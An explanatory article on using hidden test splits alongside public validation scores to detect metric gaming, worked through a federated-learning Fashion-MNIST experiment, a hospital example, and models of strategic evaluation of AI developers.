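# Hidden test sets and public validation sets: detecting metric gaming by withholding the welfare measure

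## Federated learning, test splits, and the difference between a metric and welfare

A hidden test set consists of labelled examples that an evaluator uses to score a machine learning model and never shows to the people who train it. Evaluators often pair it with a public validation set, whose examples or scores everyone can see and use to improve the model. The pairing began as a precaution against models that do well only on the examples used to build them. An evaluator can also use it when rewarding people for a score, by publishing that score and keeping a separate hidden test for the outcome that matters. If the public score rises while the hidden one falls, people may be improving the score at the expense of the outcome it was meant to represent.

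*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement in federated learning, in which many data holders train one shared model without handing over their data. This is a useful place to start because the coordinator can observe very little of what the participants do and has to rely on scores.

### One round of federated learning

The method comes from Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on the photos and typed text on people's phones, which were often too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre. They left the data on the phones and sent the model there instead. Each phone is a client, meaning a participant that trains on its own data and reports an update. A server coordinates the clients, combines their updates and evaluates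 the shared model. Kim and colleagues have organisations in mind rather than phones, for instance in healthcare or finance, but a round runs in much the same way:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. In the original method the server picks a random fraction of the clients each round.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, adjusting the parameters a little at a time to reduce the model's errors.
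3. Each client reports its adjusted parameters, or the change in them, to the server.
4. The server averages the reports. A client with n_k of the n training examples gets a weight of n_k/n, so large data holders count for more.
5. The server evaluates the new shared model on examples of its own. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyse, it also hands out rewards, audits and penalties on the strength of the results. Then the next round begins.

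The server can't observe step 2. In step 3 it receives a list of numbers (about 1.7 million for one of the small image models that McMahan and colleagues trained), which doesn't identify the examples the client used or left out. The client may have reported its honest result, added noise to protect privacy, or chosen the numbers strategically. The server can't recompute the honest result to check, because that would require the client's data.

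An unusual update isn't much evidence of gaming either. McMahan and colleagues stress that one user's data will not be representative of the whole population, so honest clients' updates differ widely too. They also note that the averaging doesn't require knowing who sent each update. Clients could therefore report anonymously, which protects privacy but makes it harder to catch anyone gaming the metric. The server then has only the combined model's scores to go on.

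### Training, validation and test splits

Machine learning practitioners usually divide their labelled examples into parts, or splits. They fit the model's parameters on the training split, then use the validation split to compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as how long to train. They use the test split to estimate how well the finished model will do on new examples.

That estimate is fair only if the test examples had no influence on the model. Hardt and Recht (2021) show in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that the error rate on n such examples differs from the true rate by an amount on the order of 1/√n, so 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the true rate to within about one percentage point.

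Tuning to a validation score makes the score less reliable as a measure of accuracy on new questions. If 100 "models" answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest will typically get about 62 right. If someone picks that model for its score and then reports the score, the reported figure includes the luck, and the model will drop back to 50% on new questions. Real tuning is less crude but has the same problem, which can get worse when each score guides the next attempt (researchers call this adaptive overfitting). Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart that called the problem "training on the testing data". A validation score is therefore likely to be somewhat too high, and the remedy is a test split that nobody tunes to.

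### Where withheld test data come from

At first researchers withheld test data only from their own models. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs began work on a scanner for handwritten characters, which they used to collect letters and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs obtained the data on punch cards, trained his method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. Hardt and Recht think this may be the first train-test split. Bledsoe had the data from all 50 writers, so only his own discipline kept the two groups separate.

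In the 1980s, Charles Wayne, who ran a speech recognition programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, enlisted the national standards institute to build shared datasets and judged the programme by performance on them. One later account says this made the research "glamour-and-deceit-proof" enough to fund.

The Netflix Prize offered a million dollars for predicting customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system did (Netflix, 2006). Contestants received 2.8 million customer-film pairs with the ratings removed and submitted predictions for all of them. Netflix had randomly divided the pairs into a "quiz" subset and a "test" subset without disclosing which pairs were in which. It published each team's quiz score but kept the test score private and used it to decide the prize.

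Kaggle, founded in 2010, made this format routine. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), Kaggle shuffles the two parts of the test set together and releases them without labels. Its server scores every submission on both parts but shows only the public score until the competition ends, when the private score determines the winners. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) mentions numerous Kaggle forum posts about public scores that turned out to be inflated compared with the final ones, though Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of the problem across 120 competitions.

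Netflix's two subsets were random draws from one pool, as are the two parts in most Kaggle competitions, so they measure the same thing. When the Netflix contest opened, the company's own system had nearly the same error on the quiz subset (0.9514) as on the test subset (0.9525). With a split like that, a large gap would be a sign that contestants had tuned to the public half. Kim and colleagues built their hidden split from different categories of example than the public one. Scores on their two splits can differ even if nobody has tuned to the quirks of a particular test set, and collecting more examples won't close the gap, because the public score may be accurate but measure the wrong thing.

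### Metric, welfare and gaming

The models here are classifiers, which sort examples into categories, or classes. Head classes weigh most in the public score. Tail classes count for little or nothing in it, and are often rare too. Kim and colleagues' main experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They scored five classes on a public validation split and the other five on a hidden test split.

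The public metric, M, is the disclosed score that rewards depend on. The welfare measure, W, is an estimate of what the evaluator cares about, which here is accuracy on the tail classes. The metric-welfare gap is M minus W. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that choosing W is a value judgement. They picked the tail to reflect settings where safety-critical or minority performance is the main concern, and an evaluator who cared equally about every class could judge the same model differently.

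Now suppose one client changes its behaviour while all the others carry on as before. Write ΔM and ΔW for the resulting changes in the metric and in welfare. The client is gaming the metric if

ΔM > 0 and ΔW ≤ 0.

The definition of metric gaming doesn't depend on the client's motive. A client that drops a rare class meets the definition if M goes up, whether it did so to save computing time or to earn the reward. A client that cares only about the reward but raises both M and W does not. The boundary is also rather sharp, since a change that adds ten points to M and a tiny amount to W doesn't count as gaming. Metric gaming is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

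To put a size on the damage, Kim and colleagues compare two runs of the same system: an aligned run, in which every participant behaves honestly, and a run in which some of them game. The Price of Gaming (PoG) is the share of the aligned run's welfare that goes missing:

PoG = (W_aligned − W_gaming) / W_aligned.

A PoG of 0 means no loss, and 0.25 means a quarter of the welfare is lost. It is negative if the aligned run has the lower welfare. Kim and colleagues read a negative value as a sign of a poor baseline and warn against concluding that gaming helps.

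PoG and the metric-welfare gap are easy to confuse. An operator can compute the gap on a live system because it requires only one run. Computing PoG also requires the aligned run, which an operator with gaming clients doesn't have and must approximate, for example with a simulator or with logs from before and after a known incident.

The gap between M and welfare can be small even when gaming has greatly reduced welfare. In a stylised simulation by Kim and colleagues, which used simulated participants and no model training, welfare fell from 0.952 to 0.325 when 30% of the clients gamed, a PoG of 0.658. The gap was only 0.033 because M had also fallen, to 0.358.

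### A worked example

In an invented example, three hospitals train a shared model to sort photographs of skin into common, harmless moles and rare melanomas, a dangerous cancer. One large hospital holds half of the training images, so its update makes up half of the average. The public validation split has 950 moles and 50 melanomas. M is overall accuracy on those 1,000 images, and the hospitals' rewards grow with M. The server also keeps a hidden test split of 200 other melanomas, and W is the share of them that the model recognises.

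In the aligned run all three hospitals train on everything they have. In the gaming run the large hospital quietly leaves its melanomas out.

| | Aligned run | Gaming run |
|---|---|---|
| Public moles correct (of 950) | 855 | 912 |
| Public melanomas correct (of 50) | 40 | 30 |
| M | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Hidden melanomas correct (of 200) | 160 | 120 |
| W | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| M − W | 0.095 | 0.342 |

With fewer melanomas in its training data, the model labels more of the doubtful images as moles. Most public images are moles, so these labels are usually correct. The model classifies 57 more moles correctly and 10 fewer melanomas, which raises M by 0.047. An operator who saw only M would credit the large hospital with improving the model. On the hidden split, however, W falls by 0.20. Both conditions for metric gaming hold, and the PoG is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

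The aligned run also has a gap, of almost ten points, even though nobody is gaming the metric. The gap arises because melanomas are harder to recognise in this example.

### Three claims about a hidden measure

The example helps separate three easily confused claims: that measuring the tail reveals harm, that hiding the measure keeps it reliable, and that hiding it deters gaming.

Measuring the tail reveals harm whether or not the measurement is hidden. In the public split, correctly classified melanomas fell from 40 to 30, and anyone who counted the two classes separately would have noticed. The overall score obscured the loss because melanomas made up only a twentieth of it.

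If the server published the 200 hidden melanomas and rewarded hospitals for identifying them correctly, the large hospital could train on those images. W might rise to 0.95 while the model did no better on new patients, and the server would lose its only fair estimate of how well the model finds cancer. To test whether hiding the images keeps W reliable, a study would have to compare a hidden score with a published one under the same rewards.

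A hidden test deters gaming only if it changes what the hospital decides to do. The hospital's reward depends on M alone, so a secret score with no consequences gives it no reason to put the melanomas back. To be deterred, it would have to know or suspect that the hidden test exists and expect to lose something by doing badly on it. An experiment on deterrence therefore needs participants who can change their behaviour in response to the test. Kim and colleagues gave their clients fixed strategies, honest or gaming, so their Fashion-MNIST experiment can show whether a tail measurement detects the harm, but not whether secrecy would have deterred anyone.

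## A federated experiment with a hidden tail-class test split

Kim and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, trained the same small image classifier on Fashion-MNIST in two runs. All 30 clients were honest in the aligned run. In the gaming run, nine of the 30 discarded or heavily down-weighted every training picture from the five classes that the public score ignored. Both runs used the same random seeds and settings, so the clients' behaviour was the only planned difference.

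Kim and colleagues call this a real-world experiment in the sense that the clients trained an actual model, unlike the participants in their stylised simulation. All 30 clients ran on a single machine, and the paper presents the results as a proof of concept.

### The pictures and the two groups of classes

Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built Fashion-MNIST from product photographs on the website of Zalando, the online fashion retailer they worked for. They shrank 70,000 photographs, 7,000 in each of ten categories, to greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. They randomly selected 6,000 images from each category for training and kept the other 1,000 for testing.

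Kim and colleagues used the first five categories (T-shirts and tops, trousers, pullovers, dresses and coats) as head classes and the other five (sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots) as tail classes. The second group counts as the tail only because the public score leaves it out. Its classes aren't rare (the dataset has exactly as many sandals as coats), so any harm to them must come from neglect and not from a shortage of examples. In a hospital or a bank, the neglected classes would often be rare as well. The harm might then be greater, since the honest clients would have fewer examples to make up for the missing ones.

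Kim and colleagues divided the training pictures by shuffling each class, cutting it into 30 shards of roughly 200 pictures and giving each client a few shards of every class. The clients' collections overlapped and differed somewhat in their proportions, but every client started with both head and tail pictures, so a lack of tail pictures could not explain a head-only update.

### Training and scoring

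Kim and colleagues picked the nine gaming clients at random at the start and did not change them. Before training, these clients removed the tail-class pictures or gave them very little weight. They then trained on the head classes, aiming to score well on the public validation split. They didn't otherwise tamper with their updates, and the server had no list of which clients were gaming.

Training lasted 40 rounds. All 30 clients took part in every round, and the server averaged their updates in proportion to the size of their datasets. Nine clients would have about 30% of the weight if the server counted all their pictures, or closer to 18% if they discarded their tail pictures and the server counted only the rest. Either way, most of the average came from clients that were still training on sandals and shirts.

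After each round the server scored the shared model three times:

- on a public validation split that contained only head classes, for the public metric M;
- on a hidden test split that contained only tail classes, for the welfare measure W;
- on a full test split with all ten classes, for overall accuracy.

The published results are averages over the last ten rounds, by which time training had largely settled. (For some of their other tests Kim and colleagues call such an average a "tail-mean". The tail in that phrase is the end of the training run and has nothing to do with tail classes.)

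### A better public score and a worse tail

| | Aligned run | Gaming run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head accuracy on the public split (M) | 0.868 | 0.972 | +0.104 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.877 | 0.888 | +0.011 |
| Tail accuracy on the hidden split (W) | 0.898 | 0.862 | −0.036 |
| Metric-welfare gap (M − W) | −0.030 | 0.110 | +0.140 |
| Price of Gaming | | 0.040 | |

An operator who compared the two runs without the tail score would see only improvement. The public metric rose by more than ten points, and overall accuracy rose too. The rise in overall accuracy is more troubling, because a careful operator would normally check that figure if the public score looked too good.

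A conventional hidden test set wouldn't have helped either. If the server had kept a secret random sample of all ten classes, as Netflix did with its customers' ratings, the score on that sample would have risen along with overall accuracy, giving the operator apparently independent confirmation that the gaming run was better. The harm became visible because the server scored the tail separately.

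A PoG of 0.040 means that tail accuracy was 4% lower, in relative terms, than in the aligned run. That would fall just short of the 0.05 that Kim and colleagues use as a risk threshold in another test. But PoG compares accuracies, and when accuracy is high, a small relative loss can mean many more mistakes. The error rate on the tail rose from 10.2% to 13.8%, an increase of about a third, which is probably the more informative figure for someone relying on the model to recognise a tail class.

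Whether the nine clients' behaviour counts as metric gaming also depends heavily on the choice of welfare measure, W. If W were overall accuracy, it would have risen from 0.877 to 0.888, the PoG would be about −0.013, and the behaviour wouldn't count as gaming.

A smaller mismatch is that the formal definition concerns a change by one client, while nine clients changed at once in this experiment. M rose and W fell, which are signs of gaming by the group, but the results don't establish what a single client would have gained if it alone had dropped its tail pictures.

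### How leaving out shirts can help with coats

The way the classifier learns probably explains part of why throwing away data could improve overall accuracy. For each picture, the network produces ten probabilities, one per class, which add up to 1. Training on a picture of a coat raises the probability of "coat" for similar pictures and lowers the probabilities of the other nine classes. An honest client also trains on shirts, which raises the probability of "shirt" again. A gaming client has no shirts in its training data, or gives them very little weight, so nearly every training step lowers the probability of "shirt".

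As an invented example, suppose a blurry garment could be a T-shirt or a shirt. After local training, the honest clients' models give it a 45% chance of being a shirt and 40% of being a T-shirt, while the gaming clients' models give 5% and 75%. If the honest clients have 70% of the weight, the averages are 33% for shirt and just over 50% for T-shirt, so the label switches from shirt to T-shirt. (The server averages parameters rather than probabilities, so real figures wouldn't combine this neatly, but the prediction should usually shift in the same direction.) The switch raises head accuracy if the garment was a T-shirt and lowers tail accuracy if it was a shirt.

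Many Fashion-MNIST garments are easy to confuse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) breaks down the errors of two larger image networks by class. One network classified all 1,000 test sandals correctly but mistook 104 shirts for T-shirts, 52 for pullovers and 38 for coats. The other classified only 670 of 1,000 shirts correctly and labelled 132 coats as shirts. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, shirts belong to the tail, while T-shirts, pullovers and coats belong to the head. The split therefore separates the classes that are hardest to tell apart, and a model that rarely predicts "shirt" will classify more head-class images correctly.

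The other four tail classes are footwear and bags, which look little like any of the head classes. The network that recognised every sandal also got 980 of 1,000 bags and 974 of 1,000 ankle boots right. The aligned run may have had a negative gap because most of the tail was easier than most of the head.

If shirts took most of the damage, the tail average understates the loss on shirts. With five equally large classes, a loss of 3.6 points in the average could be a loss of 18 points on shirts and none on the rest. This is a guess, because the published results give only the averages over five classes. A server has the labels for its own test pictures, so it could easily score each class separately. An evaluator who cares about every tail class has good reason to do this, because an average can hide a large loss in one class, just as overall accuracy hid the loss in the tail.

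Overall accuracy may also have been higher because the aligned run wasn't especially good. Kim and colleagues chose their training settings so that the honest model would reach about 0.88. In the benchmark that Xiao and colleagues published with the dataset, a support vector classifier, an older and simpler kind of model, reached 0.897 when trained on all the data in one place. The honest model could evidently still improve on the head classes, and the gaming clients' extra focus on those classes may have produced some of that improvement.

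This also affects the PoG. Kim and colleagues formally define it relative to the best welfare that honest clients could achieve, but the experiment uses the welfare that one set of honest clients achieved with modest training. Longer or better training might have raised tail accuracy in both runs, and these figures don't show whether the difference between them would have grown or shrunk.

### Robustness checks

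The main results come from one pair of runs, so they could partly reflect chance. One source of chance is the choice of test pictures. If the hidden split contains all 5,000 tail pictures in the standard test set, each tail score has a standard error of about half a percentage point. A drop of 3.6 points is several times larger than such errors would normally produce. But training is also random, so two honest runs with different seeds would not end with identical scores.

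Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with several seeds and with modest changes to the learning rate and the number of passes clients made through their data. The honest configuration always had higher tail accuracy and a lower public score than the gaming configuration. They also tried having 20% and 40% of clients game, and both the gap and the PoG grew with that share.

In a third check, they moved some classes between the head and the tail, and accuracy again fell on whichever classes the public metric neglected. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend entirely on having shirts in the tail. A list of the classes they moved would make this evidence stronger, because a tail with coats instead of shirts would still have a class that is hard to distinguish from those in the head.

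Kim and colleagues describe all of these checks in words, without giving numbers. The checks make the direction of the effect quite credible but provide little information about its size. Kim and colleagues do give numbers for two other comparisons, which they ran on the same dataset for other purposes and with the data divided differently. Tail accuracy fell by just over five points in those comparisons, so the 3.6 points in the main result may be somewhat low.

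### Separating the two parts of the gap

The gap widened by 0.140, but tail accuracy fell by only 0.036, so the public score must have risen by the remaining 0.104. The model could have got better at head classes in general or only at the particular pictures in the public split. Only the first kind of improvement would help someone classify new pictures.

The overall accuracy allows an estimate of each part. The arithmetic below is not in Kim and colleagues' paper. Write A for overall accuracy and H for accuracy on head pictures that clients have never seen. If half the full test split consists of head pictures, and the other half consists of the tail pictures used for W, then

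A = (H + W) / 2, and so H = 2A − W.

For the aligned run this gives 2 × 0.877 − 0.898 = 0.856. For the gaming run it gives 2 × 0.888 − 0.862 = 0.914. The metric-welfare gap then splits into two pieces:

M − W = (M − H) + (H − W).

The first piece compares public and unseen pictures of the same head classes. The second compares head and tail classes using only unseen pictures.

| | Aligned run | Gaming run | Change |
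|---|---|---|---|
| Public against unseen head pictures (M − H) | 0.012 | 0.058 | +0.046 |
| Unseen head against unseen tail (H − W) | −0.042 | 0.052 | +0.094 |
| Whole gap (M − W) | −0.030 | 0.110 | +0.140 |

About a third of the widening comes from the difference between public and unseen pictures, and about two thirds from the difference between head and tail classes. The second part combines a real gain of 0.058 on the head classes with a loss of 0.036 on the tail. That tail loss is the loss of welfare, and it accounts for only about a quarter of the widening, so an operator who took the widening as a measure of the harm would overstate it almost fourfold.

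On a test set of 10,000 pictures, the gaming run would classify 290 more head pictures correctly but 180 fewer tail pictures. The net gain of 110 is the small rise in overall accuracy that would have reassured the operator.

The 0.046 advantage on the public pictures needs a different explanation, since it didn't carry over to new pictures of the same kinds of clothing. The gaming clients never responded to a score, so the cause can't be adaptive overfitting. A likelier cause is that their training included some of the public pictures, or others from the same pool. Kim and colleagues do describe these clients as overfitting to the public split.

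*Beyond Accuracy* reports errors that also make it hard to believe that a small network could recognise 97.2% of unseen head pictures. One of the larger networks in that paper misclassified 39 of 1,000 T-shirts as pullovers and 41 as coats. These are all head classes, so a model would not avoid such errors merely by sacrificing accuracy on shirts. An accuracy of about 91% on unseen head pictures is easier to believe.

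All of this assumes that the full test split is half head and half tail. That is reasonable, because Xiao and colleagues' description implies that the standard test set has 1,000 pictures per class, and Kim and colleagues report using the standard dataset with its 10,000 test pictures. But the estimate is sensitive to this assumption. The same method would attribute nearly all of the widening to the difference between head and tail classes if only a third of the full split were head pictures, and about half if 70% were. Rounding in the published scores matters much less and could shift either part by at most 0.004.

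Measuring H directly would be better. Kim and colleagues supplied a notebook that reruns the experiment, and a small addition would score the head half of the test set separately. A server with its own hidden split could do the same from the start by withholding some head pictures as well as the tail ones. Separate scores would then distinguish a model that has learned the public pictures from one that has neglected the tail, which would otherwise have to be inferred from an overall score.

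### Reading the hidden score without an aligned run

Kim and colleagues could compare the two runs because they decided how every client behaved. An operator whose clients had been gaming the metric from the first round would have only the gaming run, with a public score of 0.972, a hidden tail score of 0.862 and a gap of 0.110.

Those figures aren't obviously cause for alarm without the aligned run, which alone shows that the tail classes were easier to recognise and that honest clients would have produced a gap of −0.030. In the hospital example a gap of almost ten points was innocent, and an operator without the aligned run might reasonably suppose that the tail classes here were also just harder to recognise.

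Watching the hidden score over time might not help either. A classifier trained from scratch starts with very low accuracy on everything, so its tail score would climb during the gaming run as it would in an honest one. It would level off at 0.862 instead of 0.898, and the operator would never see a fall. If clients start out honest and begin gaming later, the operator can use the earlier rounds as a rough baseline, but in this experiment the nine clients gamed from the outset.

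The claim that an operator would mistake the gaming run for an improvement therefore applies only to an operator who has already seen something like the aligned run. The hidden split is very informative for that operator, since the tail score drops while everything else goes up. An operator without a baseline would still learn how well the model does on the tail, and might decide that 86% isn't good enough, but couldn't tell how much of the shortfall was due to gaming.

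### Secrecy was not varied

The pictures behind the public and hidden scores differ both in who can see them and in which classes they show. The table groups the scores by both features. Each cell gives the aligned score followed by the gaming score, and the scores for unseen head-class pictures are estimates from the decomposition.

| | Head classes | Tail classes |
|---|---|---|
| Public pictures | 0.868 → 0.972 | no score |
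| Unseen pictures | 0.856 → 0.914 | 0.898 → 0.862 |

Kim and colleagues compared the top left cell with the bottom right. They could not tell what secrecy contributes, because that requires comparing a published tail score with a hidden one (the two cells on the right), and their experiment had no published tail score.

The nine gaming clients had a fixed strategy, so they would have sent the same updates even if the server had announced the tail score after every round. The score would still have fallen from 0.898 to 0.862. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that a server should keep the tail score secret.

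The experiment also doesn't show whether rewards would lead clients to game the score, because the researchers programmed nine clients to do so and then measured the consequences. Kim and colleagues list these fixed strategies among their limitations, but they interpret the results as showing that self-interested clients can push a system towards a high public score and low welfare when rewards depend on a narrow slice of performance. Whether real hospitals or banks would do the same would depend on the size of the reward and what else they wanted from the shared model. A hospital that planned to use the model on its own patients would have a reason to keep its rare cases in the training data even if the public score left them out.

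To test whether hiding the tail split changes clients' behavior, researchers could run the experiment once with a published split and once with a hidden one. In each run, every client would try training with and without its tail pictures and keep whichever option earned the higher reward. The researchers would also need a separate set of tail pictures that no client saw and no reward depended on. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a high score on the published pictures reflected a better model or one that had merely learned those pictures.

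Hiding the tail split wouldn't necessarily give better results than publishing it. Clients might train on the tail pictures if they could see them, but clients that could see their tail score might also discover that they were doing badly on shirts and put the shirts back into training. The outcome could also depend on whether the server published the pictures or only the score.

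## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

A server can keep its tail pictures secret and still tell clients which classes the pictures show, how much those classes count and how well the model did on them. Keeping each of these four things secret guards against something different and hinders honest participants in a different way.

| What the evaluator withholds | What this guards against | Cost to honest participants |
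|---|---|---|
| The examples | Training on the test or memorising its answers | They can't check the test for mistakes |
| Only the labels | Copying the answers | They can study the examples but not learn from them |
| The class mix | Dropping classes that the test leaves out | They don't know which classes need work |
| The weights | Concentrating on whatever counts most | They may prepare for the wrong thing |
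| The scores | Using past scores to choose the next submission | They can't tell whether a change helped |
| The existence of the test | Behaving well only for the test | They can't prepare for it at all |

Withholding just the labels, as Netflix and Kaggle did, works only if contestants can't supply the labels themselves. Netflix's contestants couldn't easily find out how a customer had rated a film, but anyone can label a picture of a sandal. A client with a few thousand unlabelled pictures of clothing could label them in a few days and train on them.

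An evaluator can also partly withhold scores. Kim and colleagues suggest publishing bands instead of exact values, releasing results several rounds late, or giving each client its own result privately so that clients can't compare themselves with one another.

A test that participants don't know about can't deter them, and it may not stay secret after its first use. Once a server penalises clients for poor tail accuracy, they will realise that it measures tail accuracy.

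### Hiding the examples and hiding the goal

When an examination board publishes its syllabus but keeps the question paper secret, students know the goal but can't memorise the answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for testing AI programmers, called a private mirror, in which the evaluator collects new tasks by the same procedure as the public ones and never releases them. A model that has memorised the public tasks should do worse on the mirror, while one that has become better at that kind of programming should do well on both.

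Withholding the class mix or the weights hides the goal itself. This makes the test harder to game, but it also keeps honest participants from working toward the goal. In the three-hospital example, a small hospital that knew the consortium cared about melanomas could search its archives for more of them. If it knew only that overall accuracy counted, it would have little reason to look for them.

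Hiding the examples would have solved only part of the problem in the Fashion-MNIST experiment. By the estimate in the previous section, about a third of the widening gap arose because the model did increasingly better on public head pictures than on unseen ones. A server that scored clients on secret head pictures could have removed that part. But clients would still have had a reason to drop their shirts and sandals, because no rewarded score included those items. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) makes the same objection to language model benchmarks that pair a public test set with a private one, arguing that developers may still optimise too narrowly for the type of task in both sets. Private tests also make it harder for outsiders to understand why a score has changed or to learn from it.

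Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, separated the effect of hidden tests from that of hidden weights in a simulated market for AI models. Six simulated developers invested in abilities such as coding and knowledge, and 13 benchmarks scored their models, each weighting the abilities differently. The researchers compared each score with how well the model met its customers' needs. When they made every benchmark private and shifted its weights somewhat, the gap between the two shrank on ten benchmarks and widened on three. When they made the benchmarks private but left the weights alone, the gap for each benchmark widened in 40% to 70% of the runs, about what chance would produce.

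One of the three tests that got worse was a test of clinical reasoning. Its public version gave 65% of the weight to medical and other knowledge. The private version moved some of that weight to reasoning, where developers had invested more, so scores rose even though the models were no more useful to customers who needed the knowledge.

Hiding examples may still be useful, because the simulation represents memorised questions only as a difference in weights, so a private test with unchanged weights had no memorising to prevent. The results are more informative about hiding weights. In the runs where developers followed simple rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities differently, and hardly any came from developers building different models. An evaluator who hides the weights and sees the gap shrink therefore can't assume that developers have changed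 their behaviour.

### Rewarding the tail openly

If an evaluator can name the outcome it cares about, it can simply reward that outcome. Kim and colleagues tried this in a further set of Fashion-MNIST runs, with the pictures divided differently among the clients and 30% of the clients gaming as before. They built the public metric from both groups of classes:

M = (1 − λ) × head accuracy + λ × tail accuracy,

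where λ is the tail's share of the metric. They used shares of 0, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Tail's share (λ) | M, aligned | M, gaming | W, aligned | W, gaming | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8633 | 0.9101 | 0.8917 | 0.8396 | 0.0521 |
| 0.3 | 0.8730 | 0.8913 | 0.8863 | 0.8470 | 0.0393 |
| 0.6 | 0.8755 | 0.8740 | 0.8800 | 0.8511 | 0.0289 |

With no tail classes in the metric, gaming raised M by almost five points. With a tail-class share of 0.3 it raised M by less than two points, and with 0.6 it lowered M very slightly. By Kim and colleagues' definition, the behaviour in the last row is no longer metric gaming, because M didn't rise.

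Kim and colleagues point out that welfare was still 0.0289 lower in that row and conclude that a better metric reduces the risk without removing it. That is true if some clients will leave out their tail pictures whatever the metric is, as these clients did. But a client that cared only about its reward would no longer gain by leaving them out, and if it went back to honest training the loss would disappear. (The fall in M was only 0.0015, which is too small to distinguish from zero in one pair of runs, so it is safer to say that gaming roughly broke even.)

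An evaluator can estimate this break-even share from a single pair of trial runs. In the first row, gaming raised head accuracy by 0.0468 and lowered tail accuracy by 0.0521. If a published tail score had fallen by the same amount as W, gaming would have stopped paying at

λ = 0.0468 / (0.0468 + 0.0521) ≈ 0.47.

In the main experiment, the public score rose by 0.104 while tail accuracy fell by 0.036, so the tail would have needed about 74% of the weight to offset the gain. The right share evidently depends heavily on how the clients' data are divided and how much the clients can gain on the head classes.

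The drop in the welfare loss from 0.0521 to 0.0289 is less convincing than it looks, because half of it came from the aligned runs, where tail accuracy fell from 0.8917 to 0.8800. The other half came from the gaming runs, where tail accuracy rose from 0.8396 to 0.8511. Changing the metric shouldn't have affected the aligned runs, since honest clients train on all their pictures whatever the metric is. The fall is most likely random variation of about a point between runs. If so, the one-point improvement in the gaming runs could be random too.

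These runs also didn't test whether clients would train on the pictures behind a published tail score. A server could largely prevent that by announcing which classes count and how much, and keeping the pictures to itself. (Repeated scores on the same pictures would still reveal a little about them.)

### Rewarding tasks that nobody listed

Publishing the goal works only for outcomes that the evaluator can name and measure. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, consider an evaluator whose tests cover only part of what matters. An AI developer may know about the missing part, for instance because it runs private safety tests of its own. They model the situation as an evaluation game:

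1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and turn the results into a score.
2. The developer builds a model.
3. The evaluator makes any random choices, scores the model and rewards the developer according to the score.

Each of the |F| tasks has a weight, μ, for its relevance to society. Welfare is the model's average score over all the tasks, weighted by μ.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer can ignore all others without lowering its score. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever such a list is incomplete, there are possible unlisted tasks and weights for which the developer won't build the best model for society. Any model that doesn't get the top published score could be by far the best at an unlisted task that matters enormously. Society would then want that model, but the developer would have no reason to build it.

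This is a worst case. Publishing the list may do little harm if the unlisted tasks need the same skills as the listed ones. Shirts and T-shirts are closer to the worst case, since a classifier can become more accurate on one by becoming less accurate on the other.

The alternative that Truong and colleagues propose is to keep the set of tests secret, draw one task from it at random and reward the developer for its score on that task. The developer then has to rely on its beliefs about what the set might contain. Its best choice is the model with the highest average score when it weights each task by how likely it thinks the task is to come up. The resulting loss of welfare is at most

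4B × TV(μ, π̃).

Here π̃ is the developer's beliefs, and B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn the developer's beliefs into society's priorities. If the beliefs match the priorities, the developer builds the best model for society.

Suppose society cares equally about maths, coding and Swahili translation, but the evaluator has tests only for maths and coding. A model's skill at each task is a number from 0 to 1, and the squares of the three numbers add up to at most 1, so a model that is very good at one task has to be worse at the others.

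| | Maths | Coding | Swahili | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator publishes its two tests | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.47 |
| It hides them, and the developer thinks Swahili half as likely as each of the others | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| It hides them, and the developer thinks all three equally likely | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The evaluator has no Swahili test in any of these rows. The developer works on Swahili only because it overestimates what the evaluator can test, and it would stop if it learned that there was no test. The developer would also ignore Swahili if it had never thought of the language, or if it were sure that no evaluator would test it.

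The example also shows how loose the bound is. In the middle row, the distance between beliefs and priorities is 0.13, so with B equal to 1 the bound allows a loss of up to 0.53, while the actual loss is about 0.02. The bound becomes useless once a quarter of the weight is in the wrong place, because the loss can't exceed B.

The proof implies that, in a single round, a developer that cares about its average reward would broaden its effort just as much if the evaluator scored it on the whole secret set instead of a random draw. The effect depends on two conditions: the developer doesn't know the set, and its reward depends on the set. The hidden split in the Fashion-MNIST experiment doesn't meet the second condition, because the tail score had no effect on anyone's reward.

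### What repeated rounds reveal

Drawing only a few tasks per round matters when the evaluator tests models repeatedly, because the developer learns after each round which tasks the evaluator used. If the evaluator uses k tasks a round, the developer has seen m = kt tasks after t rounds.

Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with the right beliefs and holds them as firmly as if it had already seen |F| tasks, where |F| is the number of possible tasks. After the developer sees m test tasks, they account for a share m/(m + |F|) of its revised beliefs, and the loss of welfare is at most 4B times that share. With 400 possible tasks and ten in each round, the share is 20% after ten rounds and 50% after forty. Writing new questions on the same topics doesn't help, because the developer is learning which topics come up. But learning them does no harm if they represent society's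 priorities well.

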